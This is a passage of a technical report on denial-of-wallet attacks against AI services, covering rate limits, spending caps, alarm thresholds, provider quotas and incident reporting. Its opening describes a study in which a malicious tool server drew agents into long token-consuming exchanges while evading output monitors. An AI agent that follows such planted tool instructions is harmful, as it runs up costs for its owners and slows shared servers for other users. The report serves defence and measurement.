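An attacker can also run up other people's bills without an account or a stolen key, by planting something for their agents to read or use. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a malicious tool server, a program that agents call to do a specific task. The server drew the agent into a series of long exchanges before returning the same result as the benign version. The model could generate at most 16,384 tokens at a time, but this didn't limit the total across the exchanges.

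The researchers ran six models on a server with eight H200 GPUs, using 261 tasks from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two benchmarks of how well models use tools. The paper's main result is an increase in "per-query cost" of up to 658 times, but cost here means the number of output tokens. The table shows four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Normal output tokens | Output tokens under attack | Ratio |
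|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-32B, ToolBench (lowest ratio) | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, BFCL (just below the median) | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench (just above the median) | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Mistral Large, BFCL (highest ratio) | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |

The median ratio is about 244. Mistral Large on BFCL has the highest ratio because its normal answers were very short, although it produced fewer tokens under attack than any of the other 11 combinations. Seed-32B on BFCL produced the largest total, 90,298 tokens, with a ratio of only 95. Token totals, which vary much less than the ratios, are a better basis for estimating a bill.

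At $10 per million output tokens, the median task under attack would cost about $0.68, compared with a third of a cent normally. These figures exclude the cost of resending the agent's history as input. If the output were spread evenly over six tool calls, followed by a short final answer, that input would add about $0.15 with caching and $0.47 without, at the previous section's prices. Zhou and colleagues consider input a secondary effect, which is reasonable with caching but less so without it.

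The 658 compares the victim's usage with and without the attack. It leaves out the attacker's spending, so it is not a cost ratio in the sense used above. A large multiple can also represent a small amount of money. Energy use for Llama on ToolBench rose 561-fold, from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about 32 cents.

Depending on the model and benchmark, the attack worked as intended and the agent still answered correctly in 76–96% of tasks. Without the attack, agents succeeded in 84–100% of tasks. The difference doesn't measure how many tasks the attack caused agents to fail, because agents may have ignored the hostile instructions and answered correctly in some of the remaining tasks. Safety monitors that read the agents' output flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. An owner who checks only the answers would have little reason to suspect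 an attack before seeing the bill.

The attack also reduced the throughput of an ordinary workload sharing the server by 35–66%, about half on average. Peak cache occupancy rose from below 1% in most cases to between 35% and 74%, so the slowdown happened without memory filling up. Throughput doesn't measure how long users waited for a first token.

The ratios would probably be lower for many real agents. The test tasks were short and needed only one tool, and the researchers used a simulated agent whose tools returned placeholder data. If an agent normally generates 10,000 tokens over a long job, another 67,000 would still add about $0.67 to the cost, but would make its output about eight times as large, not 244 times.

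The total damage depends on how many people's agents use the hostile tool. Zhou and colleagues measured what happened after an agent had chosen the tool, so their results don't show how often agents would choose it. The 1,000 uses in the earlier table are therefore a guess. With only ten uses, the attacker would have spent $10 to cause $6.70 of damage.

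## Setting limits and alarms

An operator who first learns of an attack from the bill is too late to prevent most of it. Limits cap how much an attack can use before anyone notices, and alarms alert someone to investigate. To configure them, an operator can record a baseline, choose a measure for each resource, set a threshold, decide what happens when usage crosses it, and test the result on past traffic.

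### From a baseline to a threshold

Most companies use AI more at some times of day than at others, so each tenant should have a separate baseline for each hour. Suppose a company with a chatbot normally spends about $100 a day. Its provider calculates the median spending for each hour over the past eight weeks, separating weekdays from weekends. That gives 40 weekday values per hour, which is enough for a median but far too few for a p99. The median is $8 at 2 p.m. and 10 cents at 3 a.m. An unnoticed attack on a few of those days would hardly change these medians.

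The right measure depends on what could run out:

| What could run out | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Gateway capacity | Requests, accepted and rejected |
| GPU time | Weighted tokens |
| GPU memory | Cache held × time |
| The budget | Dollars |
| Users' patience | Share of tasks that fail |

A simple budget rule is to raise an alarm when an hour's spending passes 3 times the median or the median plus $20, whichever is larger. This sets the threshold at $28 at 2 p.m. and $20.10 at 3 a.m. Without the fixed $20, the 3 a.m. threshold would be 30 cents, which one heavy request would reach. If the provider checks the running total every minute, one heavy request per second sets off the alarm within about two minutes.

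A patient attacker could stay below this threshold by adding $15 an hour, or $360 a day. A second threshold, set at three times the normal daily total of $100, would catch this after about 16 hours. An attacker who added only $150 a day would stay below both thresholds and cost $4,500 a month, so someone should also check the monthly trend.

The response to an alarm should depend on how sure the operator is that it signals an attack and how easy the action is to reverse. If the alarm is false, an email or a temporary slowdown does little harm, but blocking a customer can do a lot.

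The operator can test the rule by setting thresholds from the first six weeks of records and counting the alarms they would have raised in the last two. The operator can then add simulated attacks to the recorded figures to count how many the rule would miss, without sending any hostile requests. For a new budget, Cloudflare (2026) advises starting with a high limit in monitoring mode to learn what normal use looks like.

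### Why a request limit is weak

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows $0.30 of ordinary use or $18 of heavy use.

Lowering the request limit doesn't help much. Miao and colleagues tested a server receiving 20 requests a minute, 10% of them hostile, so the attack was only two requests a minute. They also report noticeable fluctuations in response time with 1% hostile requests, which at the same rate is one every five minutes. Any request limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless for conversation.

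Designers of web interfaces faced the same problem with GraphQL, a query language that lets a program request nested data all at once. A request for 100 customers returns 100 records, and adding the last 50 orders of each returns about 5,000 more. GitHub therefore gives users an hourly allowance of points and deducts some for each query according to how many records it could return. Shopify deducts an estimate before running the query and gives back the difference afterwards. Several AI providers now do much the same with tokens, although the length of an answer is harder to predict than the size of a database query's result.

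### What the other limits stop and miss

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Floods of small requests | A few heavy requests |
| Tokens per minute | Streams of long new prompts and long answers | Cached prompts, if they don't count, and memory held for a long time |
| Simultaneous requests | A pile-up on a slow server | A few very large requests |
| Memory quota per tenant | One tenant filling the cache | Many accounts acting together |
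| Cap on each answer | Answers that don't end | Agents that make many calls |
| Admission control | Accepting more work than memory can hold | Unfair use of the places available |
| Spending cap | An unlimited bill | Slowness, and it can cause an outage |

**Token limits** control spending better than a request limit does. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation on the Start tier can send Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. With only the request limit, it could spend $20 a minute on ordinary requests or $1,200 on heavy ones, a 60-fold difference. The token limits allow about 1,333 ordinary requests a minute, costing $6.67, or 20 heavy ones, costing $6.

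This limit leaves a gap because Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards it. The exemption is reasonable, since caching saves prefill work, and it helps agents a lot. But 4,000 requests a minute that each reread 100,000 cached tokens would cost $80 a minute, ten times as much as all the new input and output the limits allow, and would also take up memory. The tier's monthly spending cap of $500 would stop this after about six minutes, if nothing else stopped it sooner.

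**A limit on simultaneous requests** accounts for how long each request lasts, since the number in progress is the arrival rate times the duration. Microsoft allows 300 at once for Llama 3.3 70B, along with 1,000 requests and 400,000 tokens a minute. The token limit would admit fewer than four heavy requests a minute. If each takes 250 seconds, about 15 are in progress at any time, which is far below the limit of 300 but already more than the 13 that fit on the eight-GPU server in the earlier example. The 300-request limit would matter more if the server slowed enough for requests to pile up.

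**Memory quotas** address the cause of the worst delays in Wang and colleagues' tests. That eight-GPU server has room for about 1.5 million cached tokens. If ten tenants each get a tenth, each can run one heavy request at a time, and none can fill the server. With 100 tenants, an equal share is only 15,000 tokens, so no tenant can run a heavy request. Strict quotas also leave memory unused when some tenants are inactive. A provider can guarantee each tenant a small share and lend out the rest, but it must then evict the borrower's requests when the owner of the memory needs it back.

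Caps on answer length are easy to set and worth having, but for agents the operator also needs a cap on the whole task.

**Admission control** means checking whether a request will fit before starting it. Akamai's overloaded GPU had room for 38,800 tokens in its cache. If each request has a 4,000-token prompt and may generate 500 tokens, eight fit. A cap of eight requests would have avoided the memory shortage in that test, but it would leave most of the cache unused when prompts are short. A better check adds up the tokens each request could need and admits a new one only if the total fits. Users whose requests don't fit still have to wait or get an error, though a quick error lets them try another service.

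### Limits at the large providers

The five providers below all go beyond counting requests, but they count tokens differently.

OpenAI sets its limits by organisation and project. It counts each request as the larger of its estimated input and the maximum answer length the customer has set. A 10,000-token prompt therefore counts the same whether the maximum answer is 100 tokens or 10,000. Anthropic counts output separately as the model generates it, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up the allowance.

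Amazon's rules are closest to the weighted counts described earlier. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives output tokens a weight of 5, 10 or 15 for Claude models, 10 for three OpenAI models and 1 for most others. The heavy request counts as much as 60 ordinary ones with a weight of 5, which matches the ratio of their prices, and as much as 85 with a weight of 1. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, have no request limit, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

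AWS's method can let a burst of requests exceed the quota, because each request first reserves its input plus the maximum answer, without multiplying the answer by its weight. With a weight of 10, a heavy request reserves 110,000 tokens but uses 200,000. Ten such requests starting together would fit within a quota of 1.1 million tokens but use 2 million. In AWS's own example of a well-chosen maximum, a request reserves 5,250 tokens and uses 9,000. Another Amazon interface has separate input and output quotas. If the output quota runs out, the model stops in the middle of an answer, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*.

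Microsoft also estimates a request's size from its prompt and maximum answer. It ties the request limit to the token limit. For example, customers using OpenAI's o3 get one request a minute for every 1,000 tokens a minute they are allowed. When shared capacity runs short, Microsoft lowers some customers' limits, usually for no more than a few hours. An attack on one customer could therefore lower another customer's limits, and the second customer might mistake this for a problem with its own quota.

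Google's *Rate limits* lists limits on requests and input tokens but not output tokens, so long answers count only toward the limit on spending. Depending on their tier, some accounts can spend at most $10, $50 or $200 in any ten minutes, an unusually short period for a spending limit. At the prices used for the heavy request, $10 pays for 33 such requests.

| Provider | How long answers count | Spending limits |
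|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through the maximum length, if larger than the input | Monthly limit set by OpenAI, and an optional hard limit |
| Anthropic | As the model generates them | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month on the standard tiers |
| Google | Through their cost | $10 to $200 per ten minutes, and $250 to over $100,000 a month |
| AWS | 1, 5, 10 or 15 times the number of tokens | Not part of the token quotas |
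| Microsoft | Through the maximum length, reserved in advance | Not part of the token quotas |

These limits protect the provider better than they protect individual customers. On Anthropic's Scale tier, the token limits for Sonnet 5.5 allow $40 of new input and output a minute, or $57,600 a day. A small business that has reached that tier should probably set a lower limit of its own. Google and OpenAI also raise a customer's tier automatically as its payments add up, so a limit that was low enough last year may have risen since.

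Anyone who uses refused requests as a sign of attack should record the reason in each error message as well as the error code. Most of these systems refuse requests with the code 429, which can mean that a customer has sent too much, spent too much or increased its traffic too quickly. Programs often retry automatically, and both OpenAI and Microsoft count failed attempts towards the limit, so an honest customer's program can keep itself locked out by retrying too often.

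### A slowdown, a bill or an outage

With automatic scaling, an attack can raise the operator's costs instead of slowing the service. Serving one heavy request per second takes about 19 of the eight-GPU servers, which would cost about $1,060 an hour to rent. If the operator allows at most five extra servers, they cost less than $280 an hour, but requests queue again once those servers are full.

A spending cap limits the bill by stopping the service, which causes an outage. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, reaching a cap pauses the service for the rest of the month unless someone lifts the cap, and recovery can take up to an hour. Once lifted, the cap will not work again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. An owner who hurriedly lifts the cap during an attack without raising the amount may have no cap when the attacker returns.

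The length of the budget period makes a large difference. Suppose a shop's chatbot normally costs $200 a day. From noon to 6 p.m. on the 11th of a 30-day month, an attacker sends it one heavy request per second.

| Cap | Cost of the attacker's requests | Chatbot unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,480 | Never |
| $8,000 a month | About $5,850 | From that evening until the end of the month |
| $400 a day | About $300 | From about 12:15 p.m. until midnight |
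| $400 a day, and $20 for each user | $20, if the attacker has one account | Only for the attacker |

The monthly cap blocks only about $630 of the attacker's requests and leaves the shop without service for more than 19 days. The daily cap results in a smaller bill and a shorter outage. But legitimate use on a busy day can also reach $400, so the shop needs someone who can raise the cap quickly.

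None of these caps works instantly. Google's caps for individual projects, announced in March 2026, have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for what they use in the meantime (Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Ten minutes of one heavy request per second would cost $180. At the rate of $100,000 a day that some victims of stolen keys have lost, the same delay would cost about $700.

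Some budgets only send alerts. Willison (2024) welcomed OpenAI's new project caps, which rejected requests once spending reached the limit. Later, contributors to the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* complained that OpenAI's monthly budgets no longer stopped spending. According to *Spend limits*, OpenAI now offers both alerts and hard limits, and a hard limit can interrupt a live service. Owners with older budgets should check whether they block requests or only send alerts.

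Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes gateway budgets, set in dollars, that cover several AI providers. When a budget runs out, the owner can have the gateway switch to a cheaper model instead of refusing requests, so users keep the service but get worse answers. The cheaper model also needs a cap, since the attacker can keep using it.

### Splitting a budget among tenants

Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives the example of a $200 daily limit for each user and a $10,000 daily limit for the whole gateway. The user limit prevents any one person from exhausting the gateway's budget, but 50 users spending $200 each would exhaust it. In a company with 200 users, the other 150 would then be unable to spend anything, despite their own $200 limits.

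To guarantee everyone some service, the guaranteed amounts must fit within the total:

total budget = sum of guaranteed shares + shared pool

Suppose 100 tenants share a budget of $10,000 a day. Each is guaranteed $60, which leaves $4,000 in a shared pool, and no tenant can take more than $400 from the pool. One hostile tenant can then spend at most $460 a day. Ten hostile tenants could empty the pool, but everyone else would still have their $60.

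Anthropic lets customers do something similar with token limits. In its example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, so the others always have at least 10,000. Customers have to check the totals themselves, because Anthropic permits workspace limits that add up to more than the organisation's limit.

A split budget depends on identifying users correctly. Cloudflare's gateway normally relies on the user names that the customer's own application attaches to requests. If outsiders can change those names, they can get a new budget each time. Linking the gateway to a login system prevents this. The gateway also records a request's cost only when the request finishes. If a user with $1 left starts 100 heavy requests at once, all of them could go through, at a total cost of $30.

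### False alarms and missed attacks

Attacks are rare, so even a good alarm can be wrong most of the time. The share of alarms that are real is

a × d ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

where a is the share of checks that fall during an attack, d the share of attacks the alarm catches, and f the share of normal checks that set it off.

Suppose a provider checks each of 1,000 tenants once an hour, which makes 24,000 checks a day, and five of those checks fall during attacks. Staff time costs $50 an hour, and each alarm takes ten minutes to look into. Each missed hour of attack costs $1,080, and an attack that the alarm catches costs nothing.

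| | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal checks that raise an alarm | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Attack hours caught | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| False alarms per day | 240 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 13% | 45% |
| Staff time | $2,040 | $230 | $40 |
| Missed attacks | $540 | $1,620 | $3,240 |
| Total per day | $2,580 | $1,850 | $3,280 |

The medium threshold costs the least, although 87% of its alarms are false. The low threshold catches the most attacks but would keep five people busy all day, and they would probably start ignoring its alarms. If software could handle the first response, for example by slowing a suspicious tenant for ten minutes, the low threshold might become the best choice.

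Published tests of detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that follow an attacker's instructions rather than denial of service, but the same statistics apply. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it gave a random attack a higher score than a random non-attack 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of cases, it still raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one. It flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are non-attacks that resemble attacks. If every non-attack had been a hard negative, only 4% of its alarms would have been real. A simpler detector based on word frequencies raised no false alarms in the same test, so high false-alarm rates aren't inevitable.

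Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector catches denial-of-wallet attacks. In the example above, an alarm that never went off would be 99.98% accurate. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) lists high accuracy for two neural networks, but these scores should be read with the same caution. DoWNet, which turns usage records into heat maps and classifies them as images, scores 97.98%, and FODWNN-DoWAD scores 99.05%. The review is right that fixed thresholds tend to miss slow attacks.

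*Persistent Billable State* (2026) tested attacks on agents that call tools. Its main early detector tracks how an agent's prompt grows from one turn to the next. In 1,050 harmless runs, it raised two false alarms (0.19%). Both came from runs where the starting prompt was so small that the detector became too sensitive. Setting a minimum starting size removed both.

With that change, the detector acted after 2.3 turns on average and let through 5.1% of the attack. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six kinds of attack without false alarms, but it took 4.7 turns and let through 26.1% of the attack.

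The low false-alarm rate is less certain than it would be with 1,050 independent runs, because these were five repeats of the same 210. When a detector raises no false alarms in n independent runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, or 1.4% for 210 runs. The researchers also chose the minimum starting size after seeing the two errors. The harmless runs were probably much smaller than many real ones, since none reached the 20,000-token ceiling. The median agent histories in He and colleagues' records were well above that ceiling, so it would have stopped most of those agents.

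### Heavy users, launches and many accounts

Honest heavy users are easily mistaken for attackers. High resource use alone doesn't identify an attack, so *PD^3F* (2025), a proposed defence against resource-consumption attacks, also considers how closely a request's behaviour resembles an attack, and uses both measures to schedule suspicious requests. This should reduce false alarms, but an attacker who imitates a real long task would be hard to distinguish from a user who has one.

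A separate baseline for each tenant helps with regular heavy users, since a law firm that reads long contracts every day gets a high threshold, but it doesn't help on the firm's first day. For a known customer, a phone call is usually better than an automatic block, and the provider can slow the firm's requests slightly until someone answers.

Customers know the date of a product launch in advance and can ask for a temporarily higher limit. If a customer gives no notice of a surge in traffic, a normal cost per request suggests a launch rather than an attack, though launching a product for long documents would also raise the cost per request.

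A product launch can exceed limits on how fast traffic grows, as well as limits on volume. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from 1 million to 10 million takes six increases, or about an hour and a half. A product that became popular in ten minutes would get errors even if its volume limits were high enough. The rule also slows down an attacker with a stolen key.

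Attacks spread over many accounts can defeat any limit that applies to each account separately. If 1,000 new accounts each use $1 a day, none looks unusual, but together they cost $1,000 a day. A provider can group all accounts less than a week old under a joint budget, perhaps $300 a day, with an alarm on the group's total. Anthropic does part of this by giving new organisations lower limits until they have some history. Honest newcomers may find the group's budget already spent. Letting them leave the group by verifying a payment card would help most of them, though attackers with stolen cards could leave too.

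### OWASP's entry and its advice

OWASP's list of security risks has also shifted its focus from requests to resources. Its first edition, in 2023, ranked "Model Denial of Service" fourth. Sauter's *Beyond DoS* describes how "Unbounded Consumption" replaced that entry in the 2025 edition. The new entry ranks tenth. It is broader than the old one and includes denial of wallet, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*.

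In 2026 it rose to sixth. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) attributes the list's new order to incidents, attack patterns and how companies now use AI, but gives no specific reason for this entry. The six-figure bills from stolen keys and the spread of agents would both be good reasons. Meiri works for Akamai, and the article promotes the company's firewall for AI systems.

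OWASP's 2025 entry recommends 15 controls. Those most relevant to measurement are limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts, limits on queued actions, and monitoring for unusual resource use. The entry also recommends "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of the service running under heavy load. For example, a gateway can switch to a cheaper model. Several other controls, such as watermarking, mainly concern model theft.

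This is sound advice, but it gives no thresholds, and its item on rate limiting mentions only the number of requests. An operator could follow that item and still allow costs of $18 a minute instead of $0.30. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls resource limits an effective defence. It lists detecting unusual prompts, adjustable limits on reasoning and tool use, and standard benchmarks for these attacks as problems for future research.

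## Reporting an attack so that others can compare it

Operators with good limits and alarms already collect most of the data a useful attack report needs, but they publish hardly any of it. The best-known reports on denial-of-service attacks still mainly describe traffic.

### What public reports contain

Besides the counts given earlier, Cloudflare's report on the third quarter of 2026 gives 272.6 petabytes of blocked traffic at the network layer and 95.1 petabytes at the web layer. These totals average about 15 GB per network-layer attack and 6.6 kB per web request. The report also covers techniques, durations, and the industries and countries under attack, but has no figures for computation, latency or cost.

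Part of the reason is Cloudflare's position in the network. A request it blocks uses no GPU time, and it normally can't see how the requests it misses affect a customer's GPUs. But it runs a gateway that records customers' spending on AI, so it could probably publish some cost figures.

NSFOCUS's *Now Released*, a summary of the company's report on 2025, also measures attack size in bits per second. It mentions the attacks on DeepSeek as an example of precise targeting but gives no figures for computation or cost. The largest attack in the summary reached 2.6 terabits per second, less than a tenth of the record for 2025, so even traffic figures from different vendors are hard to compare.

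No security vendor or AI company appears to regularly publish GPU time, tokens or waiting times for real attacks. The closest public figures are bills from stolen keys, and those mostly describe the worst cases.

### Why two attacks are hard to compare

**GPU time** depends on the hardware. At the slowest speed listed in SemiAnalysis' figures for DeepSeek R1, a GB200 processes about 11 times as many tokens per hour as an H100. An attack that used 1,000 GPU-hours on H100s might therefore have used about 90 on GB200s.

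The GPU time attributed to a request also depends on how the operator divides a shared server's time among requests. Gaikwad defines GPU-hours per request as the request's total time multiplied by the number of GPUs it uses. By that formula, a heavy request that spends 250 seconds on the eight-GPU server takes 0.56 GPU-hours. But 13 such requests share the server, so an equal share for each is 0.04 GPU-hours. Gaikwad lists shared servers as an open issue with the definition.

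**Memory** figures can differ for a similar reason. Gaikwad's formula for the KV cache uses the model's full hidden size, so its result for Qwen2.5-7B is seven times the correct figure calculated earlier. Reporting the cache occupancy that the server measures avoids this error.

Token counts depend on the tokeniser, the meaning of a latency figure depends on the response time the provider promised, and dollar costs depend on the price list and its date. Readers who know these details can correct for some of the differences, but a bare "10 million tokens" or "$5,000" is hard to interpret.

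For tests on different hardware, the IETF methodology draft recommends reporting tokens per GPU-second, or tokens per second for each dollar of hourly cost. It also requires the same requests in the same order, and at least three runs for any claim that one system is better. A real attack happens once, on one company's servers, but the operator could record the length and arrival time of each request, without its text, so that others could replay the load on their own machines.

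Companies also have reasons to keep these figures secret. Cache size and maximum load would show competitors how much capacity a company has, and cost per token would show customers its profit margin. The draft also warns that benchmark results can reveal "system capacity limits useful for DoS planning".

Percentages reveal less than absolute numbers, so a company could publish that its cache was full and that a fifth of requests failed, and share the absolute numbers in confidence with regulators or affected customers. Outsiders would know how badly the attack affected the service, but not whether the same attack would have harmed a larger one.

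### A minimum report

The methodology draft includes a short template for benchmark results. It covers the model, hardware, software, test load, latency and throughput, but omits cost, failed requests and cache occupancy, all of which an attack report needs.

The attack in this table is invented. A small company runs a 70-billion-parameter chat model on one eight-GPU server like the one in earlier examples. Someone with free accounts sends the model heavy requests for two hours.

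| Line | Invented attack | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.19 Mbps of hostile text and 0.19 Mbps of legitimate text | To check whether the network was the problem |
| Requests | 400 hostile, of which 340 finished; 33,000 legitimate | To calculate the work per request |
| Weighted tokens | 51 million hostile, 80 million legitimate, with weights of 1 for input and 5 for output | To compare the amount of work |
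| Peak KV-cache occupancy | 100%, normally 10% | To see whether the server ran out of memory |
| p99 time to first token for other users | Over 60 seconds, normally 0.6, measured at the gateway | To see how long the unluckiest users waited |
| Failed requests | 20% of the number expected, with a 10-second limit for the first token; 1,500 of 5,000 users affected | To judge whether the attack denied service |
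| Duration | Hostile requests from 14:00 to 16:00 UTC on 3 November 2026, disruption from 14:05 to 16:05 | To separate the attack from its effects |
| Extra cost | $600, made up of $400 in refunds and $200 in staff time | To measure the financial damage |
| Model and hardware | Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit weights, on vLLM, with eight 80 GB H100s | To convert the other figures |
| Limits in force | 60 requests a minute per account, 10,000 tokens per answer, no memory quota | To see what the attack got past |

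The record attack had more than 150 million times as much traffic as this one. Hostile requests were 1.2% of all requests here but accounted for 39% of the weighted tokens. They also accounted for about 97% of the cached tokens the GPUs read during decode, so the report needs to give the occupancy figure alongside the weighted count.

The weighted count is useful only if the report also gives its weights and the raw counts, which in this case are 34 million input and 3.4 million output tokens for the hostile requests. Readers who prefer other weights can then recalculate it. For example, OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, a plan for reserved capacity, counts each GPT-5.4 output token as 6 input tokens, which would make the hostile total 54 million.

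A report also needs to give the denominator of the failure rate, for the same reason. The company expected 36,000 legitimate requests in those two hours. It received 33,000, of which 28,800 met the limit, so the failed share was 20% of the expected requests but only 13% of those that arrived. Of the requests received, 1,000 (3%) ended in an error after a minute, so the p99 has to be above 60 seconds.

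The extra cost also depends on how it is calculated. At $2 and $10 per million tokens, a business buying the tokens from a provider would have paid $102 for the hostile requests. This company already had the server, so its losses were refunds and staff time. A report should give the method used to calculate the cost, the price list and its date, and the amount the attacker spent, if known.

In *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems*, Gaikwad (2026) also asks testers to disclose the maximum batch size, the maximum sequence length and the memory available for the cache. The cache memory is particularly useful to know after an attack. About 12 hostile requests were in progress at a time and held roughly 1.2 million tokens in a cache with room for 1.5 million. A provider with 20 such servers could work out that the same attack, spread evenly across them, would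 take up about 4% of its cache and probably delay nobody.

### EU thresholds for cloud providers

Some binding rules already measure an incident by its impact. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out when cloud providers and some other digital companies must treat an incident as significant, which means they have to notify the authorities. For a cloud provider, any of these is enough:

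- The service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- Availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's EU users, or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.
- The incident causes, or could cause, the provider a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

Other triggers mostly concern compromised data, unauthorised access and harm to people. None of the thresholds for cloud providers is based on traffic volume.

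Under the regulation's preamble, limited availability includes a service that is "considerably slower than average response time". A resource-consumption attack can therefore count as limiting availability even if every request eventually succeeds. The European Commission gives no number for "considerably" for cloud services, but for DNS providers the threshold is an average response time above 10 seconds for more than an hour.

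If the regulation covered the company in the invented attack, and all its users were in the EU, the incident would probably qualify, because it disrupted service for two hours and affected 30% of users. But it isn't clear whether a user who got one slow answer counts as affected. The financial test would matter only if the company's turnover was below about $12,000 a year.

The financial test suits denial-of-wallet attacks poorly because it counts the provider's own loss, including compensation to customers, forgone revenue and the cost of an investigation. If a thief runs up $1 million on a customer's account and the provider doesn't cancel the bill, the provider may have lost almost nothing by this test.

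Small incidents count together, however, if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and their combined loss exceeds the financial threshold. For example, three attacks within six months that cost €200,000 each and exploited the same missing limit would qualify at a provider with a turnover of €20 million.

It is less certain which AI services the regulation covers. An annotated copy, the European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024), defines a cloud computing service as one that gives on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". GPU rental clearly fits this definition, and selling access to a model through an API arguably does too. A shop doesn't become a cloud provider by renting a model for its website's chatbot.

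### Latency commitments

Contracts for AI capacity sometimes cover speed as well as availability. Microsoft (2024) announced a 99% latency commitment for token generation. The company also lists latency targets for each model that customers can reserve capacity on.

Under its plan, OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime and a speed that depends on the model. For GPT-5.5 the commitment is "99% > 50 tokens per second", which OpenAI calculates from the median request latency in each five-minute period. Presumably the median has to be fast enough in 99% of the periods. Microsoft uses the same calculation for its pay-as-you-go priority service, with a target of 100 tokens per second for GPT-5.5.

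A customer should not rely on these commitments to detect an attack. Nearly half the requests in a period could be extremely slow without affecting the median. If the provider assesses the target monthly, the median can also be too slow in 86 of the 8,640 five-minute periods in a 30-day month, or for more than seven hours. The two-hour attack above would cover only 24 periods. The uptime promise is stricter, since 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, but a slow service may still count as up.

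### Refunds for charges caused by an attack

Cloud companies offer some customers credits for attack-related charges, but these schemes were designed for websites. AWS's Shield Advanced protection plan gives credits only for data transfer, web requests, DNS queries, load balancers and extra virtual machines that automatic scaling started in response to the attack, so charges for model usage do not qualify.

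A business that pays for tokens through Amazon's model service therefore can't use the scheme to recover their cost. A business that runs its own model on Amazon's virtual machines might recover the cost of extra GPU machines, if it had protected them before the attack. In the earlier example, five extra servers for six hours would cost about $1,680. The customer must apply within 15 days after the end of the billing month, and AWS has to agree that a DDoS attack occurred, which could be hard to show if the attack consisted of a few hundred valid requests from paying accounts. The customer can spend any credit only on Shield Advanced.

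Microsoft credits customers for the cost of scaling out protected resources during an attack. Its examples include virtual machines, its Kubernetes service (which runs programs across many machines), and data passing through firewalls and gateways. Microsoft's overview describes the protection as being for services in a customer's virtual network, so it seems unlikely to cover token charges for a model that Microsoft hosts.

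### The status of the Internet-Drafts

Better reports would be easier to write if the industry agreed on terms. Gaikwad's drafts on terminology, methodology and profiles are the most detailed attempt to define them for language-model services, but none is a standard. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless their author renews or replaces them.

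Gaikwad published the current version of the profiles draft on 9 August 2026. It expires on 10 February 2027, as does the terminology draft. The IETF lists the profiles draft as an individual submission outside any of its publication streams, so the IETF has not endorsed it. The methodology draft also has an August version.

The three drafts are more useful for testing a server before an attack than for describing the attack afterwards. The terminology draft discusses attackers who exhaust memory, computation or the queue. It gives the highest load at which a system still meets its targets and the rate at which it admits requests as indicators of the system's resilience. The methodology draft includes a test that sends a server 110%, 125% and 150% of the simultaneous requests it can handle, but leaves out hostile inputs. None of the three defines a format for attack reports.

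The related draft *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) covers the networks that connect GPUs and expires on 13 February 2027. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) covers detecting faults in a model's output and expires on 12 February 2027. *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026), a draft from April, was due to expire on 12 October 2026 unless renewed. Because these drafts expire, anyone who uses their definitions in an attack report should give the draft's version and date, and preferably write out the definition.
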